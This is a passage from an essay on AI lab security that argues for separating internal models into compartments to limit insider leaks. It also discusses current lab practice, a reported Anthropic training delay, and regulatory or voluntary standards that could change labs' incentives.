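Customers, especially those in national security, can push labs towards separate models. Press reports have described plans to train versions of commercial models on classified data, though it is unclear how far they have gone. Under the labelling rule, any such version would carry the restrictions of its training data, so the lab couldn't merge it into the model that everyone else uses. The version would need separate servers, cleared staff and its own testing. Once the lab had paid for these, it could extend them to its own most valuable research more cheaply.

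Requiring clearances is less useful, because it controls who may work at the lab but doesn't limit what each of them can learn there. In *AI 2027*, a defence contract obliges OpenBrain to get clearances for everyone who works on its models. Some foreign staff and safety sympathisers lose their jobs, and a spy who isn't a Chinese national keeps passing secrets to Beijing.

It is also in a lab's own interest to separate its models, because insiders could sell its secrets. Aschenbrenner thought that only dozens of people at a lab needed the implementation details of any one breakthrough, while thousands across the leading labs had access to the most important secrets. He also worried that a Chinese lab could offer any of these people $100 million to change sides. Compartments reduce the number of people worth bribing, but a shared model that answers everyone's questions increases it again, because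 a new recruit with an ordinary login might get details that only a few colleagues once knew.

This concern is based on a real case. In early 2024, the US Attorney General announced the arrest of a man accused of taking AI code from Google to China. Aschenbrenner says the theft took place in 2022 and 2023.

Strong competition and strict secrecy can apparently coexist, as they do in quantitative trading. Several people told Aschenbrenner that they could destroy their firm's advantage in an hour's conversation with a competitor, yet such firms keep their edge. But AI labs have less reason to be as careful, because a trading firm bears nearly all of the damage from losing its secrets, while more of the damage from a lab's leak falls on others.

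### What labs do now

There is little public evidence about compartments inside AI labs. In 2024, Aschenbrenner wrote that the leading labs had basically no internal silos. In 2026, Buck and Anders described some compartmentalisation, but estimated that a technical employee still learns more than half of what the chief executive knows and an informed outsider doesn't. Labs can keep whole projects from the public. OpenAI kept the reasoning methods behind its o1 model secret for about ten months, and finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it.

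These accounts describe what people know, but they don't show whether the counterparts of ALPINE and SUMMIT at a real lab share a model trained on both teams' work. A lab could have strict rules about who can read which documents and still train an internal assistant on all of them.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic gave a clearer sign of how it weighs speed against security. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that day that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei, the CEO, said the delay was primarily to improve the model's alignment and the security guarding its weights, and that no incident had prompted it. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also stopped the general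 release of new advanced models until its safety and security measures catch up.

Six weeks is about 1.4 months, slightly longer than the delay that separation causes each year in the break-even example. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in such a close race. At least one leading lab will therefore accept a visible delay without waiting for a theft.

But research continued during the delay, so the actual setback was probably much smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project's model estimates it delayed dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, which the project's forecasters consider a slight underestimate. Compartments would slow the research itself, every year. Anthropic was also protecting a finished set of weights from outsiders, which doesn't require restricting what its own teams share. So the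 delay is weak evidence that a lab would give up pooled learning.

### What could change the incentives

A shared standard might solve the problem in the two-lab example. If every American lab had to keep its most sensitive compartments on separate systems, none would lose ground to the others by complying. The standard could take its wording from RAND's security levels. Aschenbrenner makes the same argument for the country as a whole, saying it is better to keep the secrets and 90% of the speed than to keep all of the speed and have every advance stolen.

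Governments could impose such a standard, but the rules now under discussion don't quite fit a model that keeps learning. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes that companies assess risks, including security risks, each time they begin training a new frontier model or deploying it internally. A shared model that changes every day might never count as new. Patel raises this problem with all regulation that relies on checks before release, and suggests inspecting the company every month or quarter instead. At a lab with compartments, inspectors could check which records were used to train which weights, and who can query the resulting models.

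Amodei also proposes that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve their future models. This is meant to slow AI systems from building their own successors, but it would also make combining what separate models learn less useful, because the pooled lessons would reach the lab's research two or three months late. If small updates don't count, though, a lab could make hundreds of them without ever triggering the wait. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that keeping this up while AI research accelerates would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

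Labs could make agreements with each other without a law. Sutskever predicted in 2025 that fierce competitors would begin to collaborate on safety, and he saw a first small step in work between OpenAI and Anthropic. Such agreements are hard to check because a company can't tell from outside whether its rival has trained an internal model on everyone's session records, and each company is most tempted to do so when the other is keeping its promise. Outside evaluators with roughly the access of an employee, which Amodei wants every frontier company to accept, could look at the training records. The evaluators would also have to be split among compartments, since one who can see all eight is as attractive to a spy as a shared model.

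Amodei hopes that good practices will also spread through recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This may not work for compartments, because researchers like to know what their colleagues have discovered, and many would probably prefer a lab with fewer compartments.
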